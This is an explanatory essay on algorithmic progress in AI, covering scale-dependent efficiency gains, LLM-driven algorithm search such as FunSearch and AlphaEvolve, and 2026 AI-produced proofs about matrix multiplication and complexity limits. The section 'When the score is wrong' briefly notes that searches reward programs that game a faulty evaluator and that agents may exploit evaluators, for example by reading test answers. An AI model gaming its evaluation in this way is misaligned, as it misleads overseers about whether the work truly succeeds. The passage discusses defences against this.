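This evidence is thin because it covers only two sizes, one about twice the other, and multi-query attention does not beat the unmodified model at either. Its main benefit is faster text generation, which was about twelve times faster in the original 2019 tests. The gain from layer normalisation shrank with size, although it is supposed to be independent of scale. The reported numbers also conflict. At the larger size, multi-query attention reached a slightly lower loss than the unmodified model, which by the team's definition should give a gain of at least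 1.

Gundlach and colleagues compared networks over a wider range. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of up to about 29 million parameters and found that, for each type, the loss L fell with computing power C along a curve of the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where 1.9 is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and A and α are constants for that type of network. In the latest version of the study, α is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments it was about 6-fold at the smallest scale and 26-fold at a lower loss. Changes made to the Transformer since 2017 hardly affected α, so their benefit stayed roughly constant.

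The team then extended the curves to 2 × 10²³ operations, which they took as the frontier in 2025, and added estimates for improvements they had not tested. The total efficiency gain over the LSTM was 21,400-fold. Switching from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed 846-fold and the Chinchilla rule nearly tenfold. Together, these two changes produced about 13 of the 14.4 doublings in efficiency, which is the basis for the study's best-known result, that two innovations account for 91 per cent of the gains. Everything else combined, including a twofold gain from mixture of experts, multiplied efficiency by less than three.

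Holding the scale fixed roughly answers the question that Hanson's coincidence left open. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that at a constant 10¹⁸ operations, the same reconstruction shows efficiency rising only 155-fold between 2017 and 2025. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain would still have come from the Transformer.

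### How far to trust the 91 per cent

The largest runs in the study used roughly a millionth of the computing power at the 2025 frontier, so small errors in α greatly change the estimated total gain. The estimate for 2023 was 6,930-fold in the study's first version and is 3,360-fold in the latest. If the gap between the two values of α were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two innovations provide most of the gain in all these cases, so that finding is much more certain than the size of the total.

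A second weakness is that the LSTM may not have been trained with the best settings. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues cut their LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 just by switching off a standard setting, and they acknowledge that better settings might further narrow the gap with the Transformer.

Other estimates suggest that the 91 per cent figure could be too high or too low. The earlier study by Ho and others, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), attributed only about 20 per cent of the gains to the Transformer, though it warned that this could be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more computing power. Forethought thinks scale may matter even more than the 91 per cent suggests, because later experiments with mixture of experts found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that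 grow with scale, instead of a constant twofold gain.

Other evidence suggests that the study misses a lot of progress at fixed scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic improvements cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs contributed nothing to this. Faster implementations explain part of the difference between the two results, because they reduce training time but not the number of operations. Better data could explain another part. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that it may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

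Much of the measured progress probably required growing computing power, but progress at a fixed scale was probably larger than the study implies.

### Whether large machines are needed to find these ideas

Researchers can find an improvement on a small machine even if its benefit grows with scale. The Transformer is the clearest example. It beat the LSTM at every scale that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and its inventors needed only eight chips. Likewise, Sanderson and colleagues classify improvements by the scale at which they help most rather than the scale at which people first think of them.

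Forethought argues that scale makes good ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had yet invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold, instead of the 1,000-fold of a well-built one, and the advantage would still be obvious. At a small scale, careful tuning of the old method can hide a modest advantage. If so, more computing power would partly replace a researcher's judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, as well as allowing more experiments.

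Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI forecasting, objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that a leading company's "small" experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of modern chips, enough to give a useful signal about ideas that depend on scale. Both may be right. Extrapolation works if researchers test at several sizes and the trend holds, but the 2020 rule for dividing computing power, which was extrapolated in this way, failed.

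### Ideas that waited for machines and machines that waited for ideas

Neural networks are the standard example of an idea that was impractical until hardware improved. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each parameter, by 1963, and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with networks suited to images. Wide acceptance took about three more decades. Deep networks need many simultaneous multiplications, which ordinary processors did poorly, and the graphics chips that did them well existed because of video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, researchers reported doing the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips. For most of this period, more researchers working on neural networks would have achieved little without better machines.

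Computer scientists call it the hardware lottery when an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Machines therefore influence which ideas look good, as well as how quickly people can test them. Capsule networks, a newer design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on chips built for today's networks, so experiments on those chips make the design look worse than it might be. This makes it harder to count the ideas that had to wait for suitable machines. Backpropagation is counted because such machines eventually arrived, but ideas that still lack them look like failures.

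In other cases the hardware was available before the algorithm. Layer normalisation, from 2016, cut the number of training steps an LSTM needed to about 60 per cent of the previous number, and it worked on the small networks of the time. LSTMs dated from 1997, so people could probably have found it years earlier. Similarly, before the Chinchilla rule was found in 2022, companies already had the computing power to train better models. From 2020 they had divided it badly between model size and training data, because nobody had run the right comparison. The scarce input was someone's decision to question an accepted rule, though checking it still took a good deal of computing power.

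Neither Moravec nor his critics are right about every period. Hardware was the tighter limit on neural networks until about 2010, while people's ideas were the tighter limit on layer normalisation and, for two years, on how to divide computation between model size and data. Hardware may be becoming the tighter limit again. Barnett found that, excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If that growth continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ operations, some 25,000 times as many as the Transformer. Part of the growth may only reflect researchers using whatever machines they have, since Barnett measured the computation they used, not the minimum they needed.

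## How algorithm design is automated

In the cases so far, people thought of the new algorithm and used computers to test it. *Metaheuristics "In the Large"* (Swan, Adriaensen and colleagues, 2020) points out that attempts to automate the invention itself are almost as old as AI research. The methods differ mainly in how much of each candidate algorithm a person has to supply in advance.

### Methods from before language models

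The simplest approach is to choose among existing algorithms. The computer scientist John Rice formulated this problem in 1976 as predicting, from measurable features of a task, which of the available algorithms will do best on it. Swan and colleagues mention a program that won several Boolean satisfiability competitions by picking a solver for each formula. People had written all the solvers, so the program could never do better than the best existing solver for each formula.

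Algorithm configuration tunes an algorithm's settings automatically. Some versions treat whole components as settings, so tuning can swap one component for another. According to *Automated Design of Metaheuristic Algorithms* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2023), people still have to supply the components and usually a template that fixes the order in which they run.

Superoptimisation, which dates from the 1980s, starts with a working program and looks for a faster one that does the same job. Early systems searched possible programs systematically, and later ones made random changes or used trained neural networks. A person supplied the original program and a way to check that the new one still gave the right answers.

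Genetic programming builds programs out of small operations such as addition and multiplication. It maintains a population of programs, changes them at random or combines parts of two, and keeps those that score well. For example, it could assemble the formula w × x₁ + (1 − w) × x₂, which blends two earlier solutions. It usually can't find whole algorithms because there are too many possible programs of that length. Zhao and colleagues found that researchers mostly used the method to fill one slot in a handwritten template. The researchers also had to write the rules for changing programs, which took knowledge of the particular problem.

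A heuristic is a rule that usually gives good answers without guaranteeing the best one. Hyper-heuristics are programs that choose heuristics or build them from parts, often by genetic programming. Experts usually define the parts by hand. Zhao, Wen and colleagues argue in *From Understanding to Excelling* (2025) that this keeps such programs from finding new kinds of algorithm.

With every one of these methods, people also had to choose the test problems and decide how to score the results.

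### The search loop

A language model trained on large amounts of code can propose sensible edits without a handwritten list of allowed changes. DeepMind built two well-known systems on this idea. FunSearch came first, in Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Its successor is the subject of Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), *AlphaEvolve*. Both repeat essentially the same loop:

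```
archive = [starting program with its score]

repeat until the budget runs out or scores stop improving:
    parents = choose programs from archive, favouring high scores
    prompt  = problem statement + parents + their scores
    edit    = language_model(prompt)
    child   = apply edit to a parent
    score   = evaluator(child)
    if child is valid:
        add child and score to archive

return the best program in archive
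```

A person first writes the evaluator and a starting program. The starting program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. In AlphaEvolve, the user also marks which blocks of code the search may change. FunSearch worked better when people also wrote a skeleton with the routine parts of the algorithm, so the model only had to write the one function that made the important decisions.

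The language model then proposes a change. FunSearch shows the model two earlier programs, the worse one first, followed by the header of a third function for the model to complete. AlphaEvolve can also include background papers, test results and instructions written by a model. Its model writes each edit as a pair of old and new code, and a program replaces the old code with the new. A fast model supplies most of the proposals, and a slower, more capable one supplies occasional better ideas.

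The evaluator runs the new program on test problems and scores the results. FunSearch discards any program that breaks the time or memory limit or gives an invalid answer. AlphaEvolve can also test in stages, starting with easy cases, so that bad candidates use little compute. Language models often make confident mistakes, but with a reliable evaluator each mistake wastes only one test.

The archive has to keep some variety, because a search that always edits the current best program can get stuck. FunSearch divides its programs into separate groups called islands, which evolve independently. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. Within an island, it clusters programs that have identical scores on every test problem. It then picks a cluster with average score sᵢ with probability

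Pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T),

where T, the temperature, controls how strongly the search favours high scores. At a high temperature, weaker programs still have a fair chance. T falls as the island fills up, then returns to its starting value and falls again. Within the chosen cluster, shorter programs are more likely to become parents. AlphaEvolve combines islands with another method, MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

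Unless someone has proved a limit on the score, the loop gives no way to tell whether a better program exists. People usually stop when the budget runs out or the scores level off. One run may also not be enough. On one of FunSearch's hardest mathematical problems, only four of 140 runs found the record solution.

### A worked example

Online bin packing is a convenient example. Items arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin before seeing the next, using as few bins as possible. Suppose each bin holds 10 units and the evaluator tests programs on two lists of item sizes: list A is 6, 5, 3, 4, 2 and list B is 5, 6, 4, 5. A program's score is minus the total number of bins it uses across both lists. The starting program is best fit, a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it.

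| Round | Rule for choosing a bin | Bins for list A | Bins for list B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The fullest bin with room | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| 1 | The emptiest open bin with room | 2 | 3 | −5 |
| 2 | A bin that the item fills exactly, otherwise a new bin | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| 3 | A bin that the item fills exactly, otherwise the emptiest open bin with room | 2 | 2 | −4 |

On list A, best fit puts the 6 and the 5 in separate bins. It then adds the 3 to the first bin and the 4 to the second, which leaves one unit free in each, so the final 2 needs a third bin. The rule from round 1 has the same total score as best fit but does well on a different list. FunSearch would therefore put the two rules in different clusters and keep both available as parents.

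The rule from round 2 is worse than the other two. At a temperature of 1, the formula would still select it 16 per cent of the time, and each of the others 42 per cent. In round 3, the model receives the rules from rounds 1 and 2 and combines them. The items add up to 40 units, so no rule can use fewer than four bins, and the search can stop.

The winning rule may suit only these lists. On a third list (7, 4, 2, 6), it needs three bins while best fit needs two, so the rules tie at seven bins across all three lists. Researchers therefore test the final program on problems that the search has not used.

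FunSearch passed such a test on bin packing. Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum. On the smallest of four public test sets, the excess fell from 5.81 per cent with best fit to 5.30 per cent with FunSearch's rule. On the largest, it fell from 4.94 to 2.47 per cent, although the search had only used problems of the smallest size. Like the rule in round 3, FunSearch's rules used a nearly full bin only when the item fitted tightly and otherwise left more space. However, best fit is a simple general-purpose rule, and some older hyper-heuristics had already beaten it.

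### What AlphaEvolve gained inside Google

FunSearch changed a single function of up to 20 lines and needed about a million proposals. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a program, and thousands of proposals are enough. It also improves with better language models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones. DeepMind used it on the software and chips that run Google's own AI, with these results:

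| What AlphaEvolve changed | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered | The rule already in use |
| Division of matrix multiplications into blocks | 23% faster on average, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% | A rule designed by experts |
| FlashAttention, code for the attention step of a Transformer | 32% faster | Code already optimised by a compiler |
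| Arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | Unnecessary bits removed | An already optimised design |

The job-assignment problem is bin packing with two kinds of space. A machine that runs out of processors may still have plenty of memory, but no new job can use it. AlphaEvolve's rule scores each machine as

−(c + m + c/m + m/c),

where c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms together are smallest when the shares are equal, so the rule prefers machines on which both resources will run out at about the same time.

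Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, because both shares are one half. A machine with 2.5 processors and 32 gigabytes free scores about −4.6. Placing the job there would leave 24 gigabytes of memory with only half a processor to use it.

This gain has the strongest evidence. Novikov and colleagues developed the rule in a simulator of Google's data centres, tested it on recent workloads that were not used in the search, and then confirmed the saving after Google adopted the rule everywhere.

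The faster matrix multiplication shows why a large improvement to one component can have a small overall effect. The multiplication ran 23 per cent faster, so it took about 19 per cent less time. This cut total training time by only 1 per cent, so the multiplication must have taken up about 5 per cent of training. The saving in human effort was much larger, because days of automated experiments replaced months of engineering.

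The chip result was more modest than the other three. The chip's designers confirmed the change was correct, but other design software later in the process independently found the same simplification. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the system's first year, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean calls a circuit that AlphaEvolve designed for the next generation of chips "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. This description seems overstated if he means the same circuit.

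According to the update, AlphaEvolve has become a regular tool for chip design. It also took two days, instead of months, to find better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory. In Spanner, Google's database system, it reduced the extra data written for each request by 20 per cent. The update is a promotional post and gives little detail about the baselines for these figures.

AlphaEvolve therefore helped speed up the training of the models it runs on, but this feedback was weak. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and estimated that each round of improvement took months. Making training 2.5 times as efficient, roughly the gain from a year of algorithmic progress, would take about ninety separate savings of 1 per cent.

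### What changed in 2026

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the language model proposes edits, but people design the search around it. Newer systems let AI agents control parts of the search too, though people still decide what counts as a good result. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes Meta-Harness, in which an agent reads every earlier version with its scores and records, then decides what to change next, without a fixed formula for choosing which earlier versions to build on. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), agents persist throughout the search and design and run their own experiments.

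Other researchers have made the search simpler. The system in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) fits in one script, makes one model call per round and keeps only the best program so far instead of an archive. It broke ten records for packing circles, at a cost of $28. Building on the best program so far may be enough for some problems, even without islands or a large archive. AlphaEvolve's own tests are compatible with this. Results got worse without evolution, but that version showed the model the same starting program every time, not the best one so far.

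The method has also spread beyond Google. An open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

DeepMind's work on quantum algorithms in November 2026 evaluated candidates by checking proofs instead of running them. Conventional computers cannot simulate the large quantum circuits involved, and today's quantum computers are too small to run them. Teams of Gemini 4 agents therefore had to write a proof for each candidate, which the proof checker Lean then checked. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that only ideas that passed went into a shared notebook, and that agents from the different teams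 met every four hours to compare proposals.

Lean checked that each program did its task and used no more resources than stated. Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) explains that for most of the problems, resource use was measured by multiplying the number of error-corrected quantum bits by the number of T gates, a particularly resource-intensive operation. For a circuit for studying nuclear fusion, this product fell by a factor of 11.8. The number of quantum bits fell only from 5,650 to 4,338, so most of the reduction must have come from using about one-ninth as many T gates.

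### When scoring is slow

The search needs many scores, and some take a long time to compute. In chip placement, the task of arranging components on a chip, calculating the power use, speed and area of a single layout usually takes several hours. FunSearch typically ran 150 evaluators at once. If each score took three hours, those evaluators would need more than two years to score a million candidates.

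AlphaEvolve needs far fewer candidates and can use about 100 hours of computing on each. But as in other research, a step that builds on an earlier one has to wait for its result. AlphaEvolve's best-known program, which finds faster ways to multiply matrices, took 15 edits to develop. If each edit took three hours to score, 15 successive edits would take at least 45 hours.

One remedy is to get more information from each test. Lu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Automated Algorithm Design via Evolutionary Stagewise Design with LLMs*, divided chip placement into stages. After each stage, the models received feedback on the layout so far and adjusted the algorithm for the next. Within 25 evaluations, this method produced shorter wiring than expert-designed programs on every chip in two public test sets, and it also beat AlphaEvolve. Wire length is only a stand-in for power, speed and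 area, so the finished chips may not improve by the same amount.

### When small edits have abrupt effects

An evolutionary search works best when a good program has slightly better neighbours. In the bin-packing example, suppose a small edit to the winning rule lets it use a nearly full bin if one unit of space would be left over, instead of none. The total for lists A and B goes back up from four bins to five. A search that found this version first might discard it, although the successful rule is one character away.

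In *MetaMuse*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied this difficulty in bin packing and in cache replacement, which is deciding what to remove when fast memory is full. They asked three language models for new cache rules and sorted 1,200 of the answers by performance. Most clustered around famous rules, such as removing whatever the computer used least recently. Showing the models their earlier answers did not help, and making their output more random helped only a little. When the models edited existing programs, they mostly adjusted the scoring formula and left the data structures unchanged.

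Ma and colleagues got more varied designs by giving the model random dictionary words and asking it to connect them to the problem. For instance, "flower" might suggest a ring of petals, and then a circular way to store data. The best rules caused up to 36 per cent fewer cache misses (requests for data not in fast memory) than rules designed by people, and up to 10 per cent fewer than rules from other methods based on language models.

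### When the score is wrong

The search selects programs with high scores, even if the score does not measure what people want. Suppose the bin-packing evaluator counts bins but does not check that the items fit. A program that puts everything into one bin per list would score −2, which is higher than the score of any program that packs the items correctly. More searching would not correct this, because the faulty program would become a parent for the next round.

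One defence is to limit what the search can change. AlphaEvolve's job-assignment rule can only rank machines that Google's scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule wastes capacity but cannot send a job to a machine without room for it. Where such limits are not possible, people need stronger checks. For FlashAttention, a program compared each candidate's output with the original's on random inputs, and then human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs.

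Agents that run their own experiments may have more opportunities to exploit the evaluator, such as by reading the test answers. *AgenticEvolve* published its experimental records and audits of access to the evaluation. A proof checker blocks many of these shortcuts, but it only checks a program against its formal specification, so a program with a correct proof can still be useless if the specification leaves out something important.

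### What people still supply

Romera-Paredes and colleagues give three conditions under which FunSearch works best: a fast evaluator, a score that shows how much better one candidate is than another, and a separate piece of the program for the search to change. They thought FunSearch was unsuited to finding mathematical proofs because it was unclear how to score an unfinished proof. In the quantum work, agents did write proofs, but the graded score came from the cost of each circuit.

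Someone has to put a problem into this form, and that can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only after seeing the first results. The researchers behind the quantum algorithms likewise credited both their own knowledge of the field and the design of the agent teams.

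People can also redirect a search after it has started. For example, FunSearch was used to raise a known lower bound on how quickly cap sets (sets of points in a grid with no three in a line) can grow with the number of dimensions. The first search raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry in it and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. The restricted search accounted for about four fifths of the total improvement.

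## What automated design has achieved on well-defined problems, and what mathematics rules out

Only a mathematical proof can show that no better algorithm exists, no matter how long a search runs. In 2026, AI models produced such proofs for problems that people had worked on for decades. The clearest case is matrix multiplication, where an AI model found a faster method and then proved that no method can have a lower exponent.

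### From 3 to 2.371

The textbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the answer is a sum of n products. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that algorithms can get arbitrarily close to for large matrices. It ignores constant factors, so methods that take n³ and 5n³ steps have the same exponent.

In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though it needs more additions. A large n × n matrix can be split into four blocks, and the method can be applied again to the blocks and to the blocks within them. Each doubling of n therefore multiplies the number of multiplications by seven instead of eight, so the number grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81, instead of n^3. For n = 1,024, which is ten doublings, Strassen's method takes 282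 million multiplications and the textbook method takes 1.07 billion.

By 1990, later researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.376 using larger identities that compute several products together. Progress then almost stopped. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives the best results of 2025 and early 2026 as 2.371339 and 2.371177. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) then lowered the exponent by less than 0.00002.

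### The method of October 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof, written by an internal AI model, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4 (2.25). The proof starts from polynomials instead of the approach that people had been refining since the 1980s. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains why polynomials are useful here. Multiplying a polynomial by a single number is the same task as multiplying a row of numbers by a number, which is the simplest kind of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two polynomials with a and b coefficients also takes only a + b − 1 multiplications, instead of ab, if multiplications by fixed numbers are not counted.

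The saving comes from multiplying many polynomials by the same polynomial A. Pass's version of the idea works as follows in a small case. Suppose A and P₁ to P₄ have two coefficients each, and the task is to find AP₁, AP₂, AP₃ and AP₄ with only three multiplications. Multiply A by each of P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and P₃ − zP₄, where z is the polynomials' variable. Then shift the results and add them:

A(P₁ − zP₂) + zA(P₂ − zP₃) + z²A(P₃ − zP₄) = AP₁ − z³AP₄.

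The middle terms cancel. AP₁ contains no power above z², so AP₁ and AP₄ don't overlap and can be read off directly. Subtraction then gives AP₂ and AP₃.

So far this saves nothing, because the combined polynomials have three coefficients instead of two. But with five multiplications and six products, there is a gap between the first product, which ends at z², and the last, which starts at z⁵. The AI model found a way to fit the useful part of a seventh product into the gap. In general, c multiplications give c + 2 results, a gain of 1 + 2/c, while the polynomials get longer by a factor of about 1 + 3/c. By repeating the trick in many variables, Pass can reach any exponent above

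(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

At c = 10 this is 2.367, which is better than the human record. At c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4 as c grows.

OpenAI's original argument takes 13 pages and proves that such algorithms exist without constructing one, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). Pass supplied an explicit algorithm before the end of the month. Amanov and colleagues extended the result to every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives another proof of the extended result. Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the October ingredients could get below 9/4, which left open whether a different idea could.

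### The proof that 9/4 is the limit

A lower bound is a minimum amount of work that every algorithm for a problem must do, including those nobody has thought of. Lower bounds are usually much harder to prove than upper bounds, since one good algorithm is enough to prove an upper bound. For matrix multiplication, the best known lower bound on the exponent was 2, because an algorithm has to produce n² entries. Many researchers hoped that 2 was the true exponent, but they had little evidence. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) says that opinions on the matter come down to "a sense of how the world should be".

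On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication cannot be below 9/4, so it is exactly 9/4. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes the argument, a proof by contradiction about a different task, checking a list for repeated items. A network of simple components can do this by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. If the exponent were below 9/4, the faster multiplication method could be used to compress many of these networks into one. Repeating the compression would make them smaller than the minimum size that OpenAI's paper proves they must have, which is impossible.

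OpenAI also wrote the result for the exponent in Lean, so a computer has checked it. In September, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had released a preprint claiming an exponent of 2. The two results cannot both be right, and only OpenAI's has passed this check.

The best possible improvement on the textbook exponent was therefore 0.75. People achieved about 84 per cent of it between 1969 and 2026, and an AI model achieved the remaining 16 per cent in one step, more than twenty times what people had gained since 1990. Automation got past a point where human ideas had nearly run out. It also ended progress on this measure, since the lower bound, proved seven weeks later, shows that the exponent cannot be improved further.

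### What the exponent is worth in practice

For n = 10,000, the powers of n compare as follows.

| Method | Exponent | n to that power | Multiple of n^2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 1,000 billion | 1,000 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 170 billion | 170 |
| Best before October 2026 | 2.371 | 3.05 billion | 3 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion | 1 |

The new method looks a thousand times better than the textbook one but only three times better than the previous record, and neither comparison is a real speedup because the table leaves out constant factors. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous, and the methods with exponents near 2.37 have the same defect. Suppose, for illustration, that the new method takes a million times n^2.25 operations. It would then beat n³ only when n^0.75 is more than a million, which means matrices with more than 100 million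 rows. Storing one of these at four bytes per entry would take 40 petabytes. As thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*, nobody has yet found a case where the 2.25 method is faster in practice.

Useful gains have come from details that the exponent doesn't measure. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's method twice. Applied repeatedly to matrices with 16,384 rows, the new method saves about 13 per cent of the multiplications. AlphaEvolve also sped up matrix multiplication at Google without changing the exponent.

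OpenAI's paper also gives a lower bound for each matrix size, which leaves plenty of room for more gains like these. The bound is half of n^2.25, rounded up, and counts only multiplications and divisions that depend on the inputs. (OpenAI has not written this part in Lean.) For 4 × 4 matrices the bound is 12, far below AlphaEvolve's 48. For n = 10,000 it is 500 million, while Strassen's method takes around 170 billion.

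The lower bound also applies only to exact methods that work for all square matrices. An algorithm can use fewer operations if most entries are known to be zero, or if an approximate answer is good enough. The number of operations needed also depends on the matrices' shapes. Amanov and colleagues show that multiplying an n² × n matrix by an n × n² matrix takes only slightly more than n⁴ operations, which is close to the minimum, since the answer has n⁴ entries.

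### Unique Games and the limits of approximation

For many scheduling, routing and design problems, nobody knows a fast way to find the best answer, so people use approximations. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that the standard approximations for many of these problems are already as good as they can be.

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve, and NP is the class of those for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore mean that P = NP, which most experts think is false but nobody has disproved.

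The conjecture is about systems of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in arithmetic that wraps round at some number p, as hours do on a clock. If all the equations can hold at once, solving them is easy, because choosing a value for one variable determines the values of those it shares equations with, and so on through the system. This method breaks down if even 1 per cent of the equations have to fail, because one bad equation spoils every value worked out from it. The conjecture states that for large enough p, it is NP-hard to satisfy even 1 per cent of the equations in systems where 99 per cent can hold.

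OpenAI's October release included a proof of the conjecture, with a version in Lean. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson explains in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026) that the conjecture makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming on a whole range of problems. This method replaces yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities, solves the easier problem and rounds the result. In Max Cut, for example, the task is to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Semidefinite programming guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm, whether designed by a person or a machine, can guarantee 88 per cent on every network.

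According to Windows on Theory's *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), work by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra, combined with earlier results, had proved NP-hardness for systems where nearly half of the equations can hold. Extending the result from a half to 99 per cent took a new way of encoding information. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, described this encoding to Aaronson as "some crazy recursive construction". Aaronson writes in *My Christmas gift* that her later lecture covered where earlier attempts had got stuck and how the new code avoids the older codes' limitations.

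### Random choices and small memory

The same release included a proof that L = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with only about as much working memory as it takes to store a position in the input. BPL is the class that a program can solve with that much memory if it may also flip coins and occasionally be wrong.

Coin flips seem to help when a program has little memory. For example, a program can look for a way through a maze by turning at random at each junction, remembering only where it is and how many steps it has taken. In a maze with a million junctions, storing its position takes 20 bits, whereas marking every junction it has visited would take a million bits. In 2005, Omer Reingold found a method for mazes that uses similarly little memory and no coin flips. The new theorem guarantees that a method without coin flips exists for every problem in BPL.

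Designers can therefore stop looking for problems that need randomness when memory is this small. But the deterministic replacement may be slow, so a randomized program may still be better in practice.

### Limits that turned out to be wrong

Computer scientists have also relied on limits that they believed but could not prove, and several of these were disproved in the same month. Josh Alman and Virginia Williams, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model, refuted two conjectures that had stood for about half a century. One was that finding three numbers that sum to zero in a list of n numbers takes essentially n² steps. Their algorithm takes about n^1.9992. The other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes essentially n³ steps. Their algorithm for this takes about n^2.9995.

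These results matter for theory but hardly for speed. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 per cent smaller than n², and constant factors could easily outweigh that saving.

Later in October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a standard version of Boolean satisfiability must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. The model's algorithm takes roughly e^(n/√log n) steps, which is still impractical for large n but grows more slowly than any true exponential. A designer who had trusted any of these three conjectures would have stopped looking too early. The hardness of Unique Games is better supported, but it also depends on the unproved belief that P and NP are different.

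### No best designer for every problem

No procedure can find the fastest algorithm for every problem. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

A perfect optimiser, which would turn any program into its fastest equivalent, cannot exist. To see why, take any program M and build a second program that, given a number n, runs M for n steps, then prints 1 if M has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. If M never stops, the second program always prints 0, so its fastest equivalent is a program that prints 0 immediately. If M does stop, that replacement would be wrong. A perfect optimiser would therefore reveal whether M ever stops, which Turing proved impossible in general. In 1967, Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest algorithm, because every program for them can be greatly improved on nearly all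 inputs.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation in 1997, show that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well when averaged over every possible set of scores. For example, suppose there are three candidate algorithms and each scores either 0 or 1, giving eight possible sets of scores. A designer who can test two candidates will find a 1 in six of the eight cases, whichever two they choose and even if the first result guides the second choice.

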